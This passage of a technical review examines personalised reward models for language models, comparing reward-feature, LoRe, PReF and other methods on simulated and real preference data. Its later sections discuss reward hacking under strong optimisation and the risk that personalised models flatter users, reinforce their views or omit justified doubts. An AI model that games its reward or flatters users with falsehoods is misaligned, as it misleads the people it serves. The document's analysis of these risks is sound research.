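| 5 | 58.9% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 70.5% | 1.8 |
| 30 | 76.6% | 7.9 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 3.3 |
| 90 | 79.0% | 1.7 |

The shared model scored 62.6%, with a margin of 2.5 points. The reward-feature model did worse than that after five choices and better after ten, so it breaks even somewhere between the two. Linear interpolation gives six or seven choices, but the real curve may not be straight. Accuracy rose by only four points between one choice and five, then by almost 12 points between five and ten. Part of that jump may be luck, because all 500 people in each run seem to have judged the same few pairs, so an uninformative set would have lowered accuracy for everyone.

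The break-even point also depends on how the developer fits the weights. With a penalty that pulls a new user's weights towards the average rater's, accuracy would start near 62.6% instead of 50%, and a single choice should rarely lower it much. The score of 54.8% after one choice suggests that the reward-feature model didn't start from the average rater's weights. The low scores in the first three rows are therefore a reason to use the penalty, and five choices may still contain useful information.

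### How disagreement limits a shared model

At $p = 0.5$, every person has an exact opposite who is equally common. Each pair then splits the population evenly, and no shared model can do better than guessing. For other values of $p$, suppose the 13 properties vary independently, and by similar amounts, from pair to pair. The best accuracy any shared model can reach is then about

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{2p-1}{2\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right).$$

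| $p$ | Chance that two people disagree about a pair | Best possible shared accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 63% |
| 0.875 | 31% | 77% |
| 0.9375 | 22% | 84% |

The shared model's 62.6% at $p = 0.7$ is almost exactly at this limit, so more training data would hardly have helped it. A perfect user-specific model would score 100% in every row, because the simulated people never contradict themselves.

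In experiments by Barreto and colleagues, the shared model and the reward-feature model both became more accurate as people agreed more. As disagreement grew, the shared model lost a lot of accuracy, while the reward-feature model lost almost none as long as it had enough features.

One experiment drew raters and users from different populations, fixing $p$ at 0.65 for the users and varying it for the raters. Both models lost accuracy, but the shared model lost much more, and its losses grew as the raters' $p$ approached 0.5. This makes sense because evenly divided raters cancel each other out in a shared model, while a reward-feature model can still learn from them what people differ about. The mismatch was mild, since raters and users cared about the same 13 properties and differed only in how many people liked each one. The experiment did not include users who care about something no rater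 cared about.

### More raters and more training

As the number of raters rose from 20 to 100, the reward-feature model predicted new users' choices more accurately. Its accuracy on new choices by the raters it was trained on tended to fall, because it had to fit the preferences of more people. A developer who tests only on existing raters might therefore wrongly conclude that recruiting more of them makes the model worse.

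The result agrees with the theory that more raters help, but it doesn't test what the theory implies about how to divide a fixed number of judgements among raters. The researchers lengthened training in proportion to the number of raters, so that each rater made about the same number of judgements. A model with 100 raters had five times as much training as a model with 20, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra training. A better test would keep the total number of judgements fixed and compare, for example, 20 raters making 9,600 judgements each with 100 raters making 1,920 each.

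### Methods that did worse

Barreto and colleagues compared several ways of adapting to the same 500 people:

| Method | Choices per user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | none | 62.6% |
| Shared model with its last layer refitted to the user | 10 | 62.9% |
| Frozen language model, with a small three-layer network and user weights fitted together | 10 | 55.4% |
| The same | 100 | 57.1% |
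| Reward-feature model | 10 | 70.5% |

Refitting the last layer gained nothing, perhaps because of how the simulated people were built. On average they like all 13 properties equally, so a shared model only has to estimate the total. A long response with few adverbs and a short one with many can have the same total, and training doesn't reward the model for representing them differently. New weights cannot separate properties that the model's internal numbers have merged. The refit may also have failed because it had to learn 1,024 weights from ten choices. Fitting weights for only the 32 most important directions of the shared model's internal numbers would show which explanation matters more.

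The small network follows a method by Park and colleagues, who fit part of the shared network at the same time as the user weights, so it has far more to learn from the new users' choices. Even with 100 choices per user, the small network did worse than the shared model, so keeping the features learned from the raters seems to help a great deal.

The researchers also gave ten of a user's past choices to two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to judge a new pair, but their accuracy was close to chance. The researchers suggest that the models ignored the examples and applied their default standard for a good answer, which has little to do with vowels and adverbs. They tested this with a simulated user who always prefers the more helpful response, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini correctly predicted 63.4% of this user's choices with no examples, which is better than chance,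 and 62.0% with ten, so the examples still didn't help.

The wording of the prompt may have contributed. The instructions were to judge quality impartially and as objectively as possible, with the past choices presented as examples to help the models understand the task. The prompt left out that the choices came from one person whose taste the models should predict. The result is a reason not to paste past choices into a standard judging prompt, but both models date from 2024, and newer models with a better prompt could do much better.

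The reward-feature model performed about as well as variational preference learning, which takes a user's past choices as input instead of fitting weights. On simulated raters who each cared about one of four qualities, such as honesty, the reward-feature model scored 61.6% and the variational method had scored 61.5%. The test covered only new choices by raters from the training data, and the two procedures differed slightly.

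### What simulated people leave out

Real people are inconsistent. One reading of the three-day repeat test is that they pick their usual favourite 80% of the time. If so, noise in the test choices would shrink every difference in accuracy to 60% of its size, and the reward-feature model's lead after ten choices would fall from 7.9 points to 4.8.

Noise would also make the choices used for adaptation less informative. As a rough rule, the information in each choice is multiplied by the square of the same factor, $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so a real user would have to make nearly three times as many choices as a simulated one to provide the same information. The break-even point would rise from 5–10 choices to roughly 14–28.

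To get closer to real tastes, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for people. Each was trained on human choices, so it reflects the average taste of some real group. They used eight models on the UltraFeedback dataset and ten on PersonalLLM, treating each model in turn as the new user and training on the rest. With 50 choices for adaptation, the reward-feature model matched or clearly beat the shared model in most cases.

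But they first removed every pair on which two or fewer of the eight models disagreed with the majority, leaving only pairs that split five to three or four to four. On a five-to-three split, a shared model that learned the majority view perfectly would be right for five of the eight. On an even split it would always be wrong, because the seven models used for training would split four to three against the one held out. The shared model could therefore average at most 62.5%. A real product also handles many pairs on which nearly everyone agrees, where knowing the user doesn't help.

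The researchers expect a larger advantage with real individuals, because averaging within groups has already smoothed out some of the differences. Individuals' tastes may differ more than group averages do, but individuals are also noisier, and a realistic mix of pairs would contain less disagreement, both of which could reduce the advantage.

### A large gain on PRISM

The largest gain with real people comes from Bose and colleagues. They took 1,286 PRISM raters, trained on half of them and treated the other half as new users. Each person supplied about four comparisons for training or adaptation, and the researchers tested the models on the rest of that person's conversations. All the methods used the same 4,096 internal numbers from an existing reward model. The results are averages over 20 random splits:

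| Method | Raters in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Shared model | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.6% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% |

On PRISM, LoRe, the researchers' own method of blending base rewards, beat the shared model by ten points for new users. PAL did almost as well as LoRe for people in the training data, but both PAL and variational preference learning did worse than the shared model for new users. Most users of a real product would be new, so the shared model would have predicted their choices better than either of those two methods.

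LoRe's ten-point gain from about four real choices is surprising, given that five noise-free choices left Barreto and colleagues' model below its baseline. LoRe's restriction to blends may explain part of the difference, because it gives even an unknown user a sensible reward. If so, some of the gain may have little to do with knowing the user. Testing LoRe with the same equal blend for every new user would show how much of the gain remains without that knowledge.

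The shared model may also have been weak. It had to fit 4,096 weights to about 2,500 comparisons. LoRe had even more numbers to fit, so this cannot be the whole story, but another experiment by Bose and colleagues suggests that it matters. They used Reddit TL;DR, in which paid workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, with 20 workers for training and 20 as new users who each gave 50 choices:

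| Comparisons per training worker | Shared model, new users | LoRe, new users | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.0% | 66.2% | 6.2 |
| 150 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 2.4 |

With 50% more data, the shared model's accuracy rose by 4.3 points and LoRe's by 0.5. These workers had judged about 4,000 pairs each on average, so much more data was available. Using it might have shrunk LoRe's lead further, though two measurements are too few to be sure. Still, a user-specific model should have to beat a shared model trained on all the available data.

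In *SynthesizeMe!*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found a smaller benefit for trained reward models on PRISM. In their method, a language model writes a description of the user and adds it to the prompt. They tested it on real people's choices from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. The descriptions made language models acting as judges significantly more accurate, but made fine-tuned reward models only slightly more accurate. A fine-tuned model has already learned what most people prefer, so a description of the user adds less.

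Bose and colleagues also simulated 1,000 new users from PersonalLLM's ten reward models, with nine choices each. LoRe's lead over the shared model was 3.0 points when users were alike and 6.9 when they were very diverse. The direction of this difference agrees with the experiments on the 13 properties. Its size is harder to interpret because each simulated user was a weighted average of the ten reward models, with positive weights, which is the same structure LoRe assumes.

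### Eight methods on three datasets

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on data with very different amounts of disagreement. P-SOUPS contains six simulated users with opposing preferences about expertise, detail and style. For PersonalLLM, they used eight reward models as users. Their only human data came from the five TL;DR workers who had judged the most summaries.

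| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 simulated | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs on which at least 30% oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| How often a user agrees with the majority | 51% to 59% | 33% to 93% | 81% to 87% |

Personalisation helped more on datasets where raters disagreed more. The benefit was largest on P-SOUPS, where the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. There was little benefit on TL;DR, the only dataset in the study with real raters, where seven of the eight methods, including the shared model, performed about equally well.

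The last row slightly overstates how much the TL;DR workers agree, because each worker's own vote counts towards the majority. If all five workers judged a pair by tossing coins, each would still match the majority 69% of the time. The observed 81% to 87% is well above that. For these workers, most of a shared model's mistakes are probably failures to learn what makes a good summary, which better shared training would fix.

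PersonalLLM shows how average accuracy can hide a shared model's failure on one user. Few of its pairs split the users evenly, yet one user disagreed with the majority on two thirds of all pairs. The shared model predicted this user's choices poorly, while a separate reward model for each user predicted them well. A method that learns from everyone's data, with a personal input for each user, succeeded only partly. Averaged over all users, however, this pooled method was the most accurate on every dataset, beating separate models by up to 6%.

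That method cannot adapt to someone new without retraining, so Dong and colleagues tested other methods on new users. With 30 to 300 comparisons from a new user, group preference optimisation, which feeds a person's choices into a small network, performed nearly as well as a model trained on all of that user's data. Giving the new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the shared model. The ranking of methods also changed between tests. On P-SOUPS, group preference optimisation failed to learn the conflicting tastes of the users it was trained on, and more data did not help.

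Personalising a reward model can make it worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues started with a model that scored well on tests of both, then trained it further on one user's choices. On TL;DR, those scores barely changed. On the two datasets with more disagreement, the model predicted the user's choices much better, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%, a loss they call a personalisation tax.

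Some of the loss may come from retraining a whole model on data with few safety examples, which can damage a shared model too. Fitting only a short list of user weights leaves the features intact, so it may do less harm, but a user could still have a low weight on a feature that measures safety. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers can add features for agreed standards such as safety and factuality. Giving these features the same fixed weight for everyone would stop adaptation from removing them, although a strong personal taste could still outweigh them. None of these experiments tests that solution.

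### Two groups of summary workers

In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) trained a model that learned a vector for each of 21 of the TL;DR workers. They used the vectors to sort the workers into two groups, then trained a reward model for each group rather than each worker. The shared model scored 52.1%, and the group models scored 53.2% and 52.7%.

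They conclude that personalisation improved the fit for both groups, but the evidence for this is very weak. The gains are 1.1 and 0.6 points, with no margins of error. All three models are also close to guessing on a dataset where Bose and colleagues' shared model reached 64%. They have hardly learned what makes a good summary, so their results are poor evidence about differences in taste.

The groups themselves may reflect little more than the random starting values of the workers' vectors. As evidence for the groups, Shashidhar and colleagues list pairs of workers whose vectors point in similar directions. In one run, with 21 workers and vectors of eight numbers, the highest similarity they list is 0.80, where 1 means the same direction. But 21 workers form 210 pairs, and among 21 random vectors of eight numbers, about one pair would be at least this similar. In another run, with 40 workers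 and vectors of 16 numbers, the highest listed similarity is 0.68, and random vectors would again produce about one pair at least that similar.

### A benchmark built from personal requirements

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question comes with a list of what the user wanted the answer to cover. A language model wrote one response that follows the list and another that avoids it. A reward model is correct if it gives the first response a higher score.

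Gemini 3 Flash achieved the best result in any subject area, 75.9%. It received no information about the user, so it had to rely on general judgement. Human checkers rated the preferred responses 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6. Ma and colleagues say that the responses differ only in how well they match the user, but these scores suggest that the rejected ones are also somewhat worse for anyone. That may have made the preferred responses easier to pick without knowing the user.

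They also trained several methods on choices from Chatbot Arena. Averaged over all the questions, their results were:

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PAL | 50.0% |
| Shared model | 59.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 60.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 64.7% |
| Group preference optimisation | 64.8% |
| InternLM2 7B, an existing shared reward model | 71.4% |

Sampling error alone is nearly two points either way, so SynthesizeMe's one-point gain could be chance. The two methods below it gained more than five points, which is too much to be explained by chance. But each user asked only one question, so these methods had no past choices by the same person to learn from, and the researchers had to adapt them to the benchmark. An existing model with better training and no personalisation performed better than all of them.

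The benchmark includes each user's earlier questions instead of their past choices. Adding ten of these questions to the prompt made reward models less accurate. When another model first turned them into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no user history. Together with the results for SynthesizeMe, this suggests that a written summary of a user is more useful to a reward model than raw history. Dong and colleagues also gave a 7-billion-parameter model the user's three most relevant past choices, and it did little better than guessing.

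### The conditions for a gain

Suppose a shared model predicts a share $s$ of a user's choices correctly. A user-specific model corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes and spoils a share $e$ of its correct predictions. The change in accuracy is

$$(1-s)\,c - s\,e,$$

so the user-specific model wins only if $c/e$ is greater than $s/(1-s)$.

Suppose a user-specific model corrects 30% of the shared model's mistakes and spoils 5% of its correct predictions. For a typical TL;DR worker, a shared model that had perfectly learned the majority view would have an $s$ of about 0.84, so the user-specific model would add only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. If it spoiled 6% instead of 5%, it would lose accuracy. For the PersonalLLM user who agrees with the majority only a third of the time, the model with the 5% rate would add 18 points. Personalisation can therefore add little accuracy on average but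 a lot for a few users.

The number of choices per user mainly affects $e$. With very few choices, a model that fits the weights freely will change many correct predictions to wrong ones, as happened after five choices in the simulation. Starting from the average weights keeps $e$ low until there is enough evidence to move away from them. Training without rater labels mainly limits $c$, because the model may then lack features that describe what people disagree about.

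Why the shared model makes mistakes also matters. If it was trained on too little data, more comparisons from anyone will raise $s$, and collecting them may be easier than collecting choices from every user. If it is already as good as the disagreement allows, as in the simulation at $p = 0.7$, only information about the user can improve predictions.

Many users make too few choices for a user-specific reward model to work. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues had enough data to write descriptions of the users who supplied 59% of PRISM's training entries, but only 18% of Chatbot Arena's. For everyone else, they could use only the shared reward.

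## Does a user-specific reward model give the user better answers?

A reward model only scores text, so the system still has to turn a user's scores into a response. It can choose among finished responses, steer the language model as it writes, or train the language model to suit different users.

### From a reward to a response

Best-of-n, which returns the highest-scoring of n responses, is the simplest method. It only needs scores computed with the user's weights, so it works with any user-specific reward model. But generating each answer takes about n times as much compute, and the answer can't be better than the best of the n responses.

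Reward-guided decoding steers the language model while it writes. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, study a version that takes the most probable next tokens, gives each token $v$ the score

$$\log \pi(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + \lambda\, r_h(x, y_{<t}v),$$

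and picks the highest. Here $\pi$ is the language model's probability for the token, $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, and $\lambda$ sets how much the user's reward counts.

The difficulty is that the reward model now has to score unfinished sentences, although its training data usually contains only finished responses. Linear rewards make this easier. If $\phi$ is the feature vector of the finished response, then the reward a user can expect from a half-written one is

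$$\mathbb{E}[w_h\cdot\phi \mid y_{<t}] = w_h\cdot\mathbb{E}[\phi \mid y_{<t}].$$

A developer can therefore train one network to predict the finished response's features from its opening and use that network for every user. The prediction is approximate because it assumes that the unsteered language model will write the rest. *PAD* similarly separates a user's preferences from how text is generated, and steers generation with a single personalised reward model without training additional language models.

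Training a separate language model for each user would be far too expensive, but linear rewards also allow a cheaper method here. *Rewarded soups* (2023) trains one copy of the model on each reward, then averages the copies' parameters in proportions that suit the user. With 32 reward features, it needs 32 copies, however many users there are. The proportions can't be negative, so the method suits LoRe's blends better than it suits unrestricted weights. *Rewarded soups* acknowledges that averaging parameters relies on an empirical finding with no full theoretical guarantee.

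Several existing methods can produce a policy for any weighted sum of features as soon as they receive the weights. Barreto and colleagues call this ease of adapting the language model perhaps the main reason to make rewards linear. However, their experiment uses best-of-n, which would work equally well with a nonlinear reward.

### The best of 40 responses

For each prompt in the UltraFeedback test set, Barreto and colleagues had two language models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B, write 20 responses each. They used 30 choices to adapt the reward-feature model to each simulated user. The shared model and the adapted model then each selected a response, and they compared the two selections using the formula that defines the user's taste. The adapted model won more often than the shared model, and its share of wins grew with the number of responses to choose from.

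Some of that growth is automatic, because with one candidate both models must select it and every comparison is a draw. But a more accurate model should also gain more from having more candidates. Suppose a model's scores and the user's true scores are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The model then ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. Its selection from n candidates beats a random candidate by an average of $\rho\,e_n$ standard deviations of the true scores, where $e_n$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The table applies these formulas to the pairwise accuracies that Barreto and colleagues measured.

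| Model that selects the response | Accuracy on pairs | Gain, best of 2 | Gain, best of 10 | Gain, best of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 62.6% | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adapted with 5 choices | 58.9% | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Adapted with 10 choices | 70.5% | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Adapted with 30 choices | 76.6% | 0.42 | 1.14 | 1.60 |

With 30 choices, the adapted model's lead over the shared model grows from 0.20 standard deviations with two candidates to 0.77 with 40. With five choices, the shared model is ahead, and its lead also grows with more candidates. The real gains may be smaller, because the calculation assumes that the models are as accurate on the Gemma responses as on the original pairs, and that they make no mistakes particular to the responses they score highest.

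The simulated user's formula is independent of both reward models, so neither model's errors could inflate its own result. But the formula only measures properties such as length and the proportion of adverbs, not whether a response is true or useful. The experiment therefore shows that the system can satisfy known preferences, but not that a real person would be happier with the answers.

### A test with volunteers

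Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF, their version of the reward-feature model, on real people. They report recruiting 28 volunteers, though their chart of individual results covers 25. All the volunteers were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with a focus on science and engineering.

Each volunteer saw 30 prompts with two responses each. PReF used the first 15 to learn the volunteer's weights and the other 15 to test the result, but the volunteers didn't know this. In each test pair, one response was GPT-4o's ordinary answer. For the other, the system rewrote that answer in many randomly chosen styles, such as formal and concise, and selected the version with the highest reward for that volunteer.

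The personalised responses had a win rate of 67% (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This interval is about twice as wide as it would be for some 400 independent judgements, which suggests that it accounts for differences between volunteers. Some volunteers preferred the personalised response almost every time, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that their features may have missed what the indifferent volunteers cared about, since the features came from simulated users who differed in only seven traits, such as humour and politeness.

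Fifteen choices were therefore enough to produce answers that many of these people preferred. But it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from knowing the individual, because only the personalised response had been rewritten and selected. If most volunteers liked concise answers, for example, a rewrite selected with the average person's weights might have won just as often. Showing some volunteers a rewrite selected for somebody else would have tested this.

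Another alternative is to ask people what they want, as PRISM did when its participants each wrote instructions for their ideal assistant. In a simulation based on their profiles, responses that followed these instructions beat generic ones 61.9% of the time. PReF won 76.7% of the time with five choices per user and 80.2% with ten. However, language models made those choices in the participants' place and also judged the results, so PReF may have learned some of the models' tendencies along with the participants' tastes.

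### Does better ranking produce better text?

Rezk and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses poorly predicts the quality of the text it will help produce. They used reward models with at most half a billion parameters to steer language models with up to 7 billion. For each method, they measured the reward model's accuracy and also the "policy accuracy", which is how often the whole decoding score, including the language model's own probabilities, ranks the user's preferred response higher.

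On the TL;DR summaries, LoRe had a reward accuracy of 82.6% and a policy accuracy of about 81%. A method that gives each user a small separate network had a reward accuracy of 76.8%, but its policy accuracy was 50% to 55%. The language model's probabilities alone gave 62% to 65%, so steering with that method made the ranking worse. Across methods, the rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model, where 1 would mean the same order. On PRISM it was 0.17 to 0.29. With only eight or nine methods, chance alone would often produce correlations of 0.3 in either direction. The data therefore can't establish that the two measures are unrelated, but they show that a developer can't safely choose a method on reward accuracy alone.

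The shared reward model also did better than earlier results suggested. On the full PRISM test set, it predicted 64.5% of new users' choices, compared with 62.7% for PReF and 56.5% for LoRe. Bose and colleagues had found a ten-point lead for LoRe on the same dataset. Part of the disagreement may be due to the starting models, since Bose and colleagues built on an existing reward model and Rezk and colleagues started from a small general language model. Rezk and colleagues also attribute it to released code that did not reproduce published results and to earlier studies that left out a shared baseline.

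To judge generated text directly, they built a benchmark called Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and titles. The language model reads an abstract and writes a title, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the author's own. The 126 new users had about 49 comparisons each. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter language model.

| Method | Reward model's accuracy | ROUGE-1 | Steered title scored higher by its own reward model |
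|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation or steering | – | 45.5 | – |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 46.0 | 99.9% |
| Shared reward, averaged over tokens | 84.7% | 38.9 | 84.4% |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 | 73.7% |
| PReF, modified for decoding | 51.5% | 45.8 | 55.5% |
| Random examples from the user in the prompt | – | 47.4 | – |
| Most relevant examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 | – |

The shared reward and LoRe differ by 19 points in accuracy, but the titles generated with them have the same ROUGE-1 score, about half a point above the unsteered model's. Putting eight of the author's most relevant past comparisons in the prompt raised the score by 3.4 points, though with a language model of half a billion parameters, the examples made the titles slightly worse. Rezk and colleagues recommend prompting with examples over personal reward models for language models with at least 3 billion parameters.

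But Pref-LaMP contains little information about each author's taste. The rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar subject, so a model can usually find the right one by checking which title fits the abstract. The shared reward's 85% accuracy suggests that this works well without any information about the author. A language model can already write a title that fits an abstract, so rewarding it for doing so adds little.

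The steering may also have been too weak to test the rewards. The shared reward, LoRe and one of the per-user methods produced ROUGE-1 scores within 0.05 of each other at every model size, so the three rewards probably had little effect on the wording or changed it in similar ways.

The examples in the prompt had a different advantage, because an author's earlier titles contain technical terms the author is likely to use again. Reusing those terms raises ROUGE-1 even if the style is wrong. A comparison with examples from another author in the same field would have shown how much of the gain came from personalization. An author might also like a generated title that shares few words with the published one, but ROUGE-1 would give it a low score.

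The results from Rezk and colleagues also concern token-by-token steering. They excluded best-of-n, which they considered too slow for this use. Barreto and colleagues and PReF's human study both selected among finished responses, which avoids scoring unfinished text. Rezk and colleagues acknowledge that scoring unfinished text is a known source of error, although a method designed to deal with it did no better in their tests. A personal reward could therefore be useful for selecting a response but bad at steering one.

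The closest thing to a reply may be Ma and colleagues' benchmark, where the responses in each pair differ mainly in whether they meet one user's requirements. They report that accuracy on this benchmark predicts best-of-n and PPO results better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks does. If so, the choice of test pairs is part of the problem. The correlation may still be too low to rely on, so developers would do well to follow Rezk and colleagues' advice to test the generated text and to use a model with examples in its prompt as a baseline.

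### Users whose rewards are hard to optimise

Training on accurate rewards can also serve some users worse than others. Kim and Choi (2026), in *To Go Far, Go Together*, point out that a reward may rank every pair correctly and still give a policy little to learn from, because everything the policy currently does earns nearly the same score. For example, if a robot can only shuffle, a reward for sprinting may give all its shuffles nearly the same score. A user who wants a brisk walk is easier to satisfy, and a robot that has learned to walk can learn to sprint more easily.

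Their method, CurriPO, trains policies for some users by starting from policies trained for others. It trains a policy on one user's reward, saves the result, and scores all saved policies with every user's reward model. Next it considers the users for whom some saved policy already scores above a minimum, and picks the worst-served one. It then continues training for that user, starting from the saved policy that scores highest on their reward model. At the end, each user gets the saved policy that their own reward model scores highest.

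Kim and Choi tested this on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with scripted users who preferred particular speeds, energy use or heights. With 12 users and noise-free choices, satisfaction for HalfCheetah averaged 0.51 with CurriPO and 0.39 with the best competing method when users cared only about speed. For Hopper, when users cared about speed and height, the averages were 0.33 and 0.18. Across the experiments, CurriPO reached 1.2 to 2.1 times the satisfaction of the strongest competitor. It took 1.1 hours for 12 users, while ordinary training on their rewards took 2.6 hours. Kim and Choi attribute much of the gain to users whom ordinary training had served poorly.

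Because of the minimum score, a user far from every saved policy has to wait until training for someone else happens to bring one closer, which may never happen. It's also unclear how much of this applies to language models, which can already write in many styles on request and may seldom need to start from a policy trained for another user. The users most likely to benefit would be those who prefer a kind of answer the model almost never writes.

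### Optimising a reward too hard

Optimising a reward too hard favours responses that exploit its mistakes, which is called reward hacking. The clearest case in Rezk and colleagues' results is the shared reward averaged over tokens. Steering with it raised the reward's score for 84% of the titles, but overlap with the authors' own titles fell by more than six points. Anyone who judged the titles by that reward alone would have concluded that steering worked.

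*One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another way to learn personal rewards, argues that personalisation makes reward hacking worse because each reward relies on few and possibly narrow choices. The argument is plausible, but Rezk and colleagues' figures don't isolate this effect, since their shared rewards were at least as easy to exploit as most personal ones. In the best-of-n calculation, which shows the danger more directly, the adapted model's disadvantage after five choices grows from 0.06 standard deviations with two candidates to 0.23 with 40.

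A developer can limit the damage by keeping a new user's weights close to the average and by using fewer candidates until the user has made more choices. *One Adapts to Any* proposes training penalties that keep personal rewards within acceptable limits. A penalty can reduce the error from a poorly fitted reward, but it also limits how closely the reward can match a user whose taste really is unusual.

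### Flattery and reinforced opinions

Barreto and colleagues warn that personalised models may flatter users and reinforce their existing views, which could contribute to polarisation and echo chambers. *One Adapts to Any* adds that a reward fitted to past judgements may amplify extreme preferences. None of the experiments above measured either effect, but selecting the answer with the highest reward can exaggerate a mild preference. Suppose a user chooses the answer that agrees with their politics 60% of the time, and half of the candidate answers agree with their politics. If the candidates are otherwise equal, a model that has learned this preference perfectly will select an agreeing answer nearly every time.

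A preference about style can also affect accuracy. One of the seven traits in PReF's simulated data is whether the user likes confident or uncertain answers. A system adapted to a user who likes confidence may leave out doubts that the evidence justifies.

Barreto and colleagues propose that instructions for collecting and selecting data should separate disagreement on subjective matters from denial of facts or departures from ethical norms. This distinction is easier to draw for a question about necklaces than for one about economic policy, where people also disagree about the facts. The instructions also don't cover the choices that new users make during adaptation, unless the developer controls which questions those users see.

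They also argue that best-of-n has a built-in safeguard, because it can only select text that the language model has already written. If every candidate is factual and ethical, the personal reward mostly affects things like style. But the safeguard weakens as the number of candidates grows. If 2% of a model's responses contain a flattering falsehood, there is a 55% chance that at least one of 40 independent responses contains one, and a reward that favours flattery will tend to select it. Steering and training offer less protection, since both change what the model writes.

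*One Adapts to Any* suggests combining the personal reward with a shared safety model that filters or restrains unsafe outputs. This could help with the loss of safety Dong and colleagues observed after personalisation. It would probably help less with flattery, because an answer that merely takes the user's side in an argument may contain nothing a safety filter is trained to catch.

Barreto and colleagues expect a reward model that can depart from the average to help people with minority views, whose preferences a shared reward mostly ignores. A system that didn't adapt to users' opinions at all would avoid echo chambers but lose this benefit.

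### What a user's weights disclose

A user's weights summarise what that person likes. If a feature distinguishes religious from secular answers, its weight may reveal a belief that the user never stated. Removing names offers limited protection. *One Adapts to Any* warns that even without explicit user IDs, a model may memorise private information and reveal it in its responses.

The number of choices a user makes limits how much their weights can reveal about them. If everyone answers the same ten two-way questions and the system fits their weights in the same way, there are at most 1,024 possible sets of weights, so in a large population many people will share each one. Thirty questions allow about a billion sets, which could be enough to identify many users. Asking for more choices therefore makes the model's answers more personal but also makes the user easier to identify.

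Barreto and colleagues suggest fitting each user's weights locally to save computing resources. Doing so could also protect privacy. With best-of-n, a central server could send 40 responses and their features to the user's device, which would select one without revealing the weights. But any reply from the user could often reveal to the server which response was selected, and therefore something about the user's taste.
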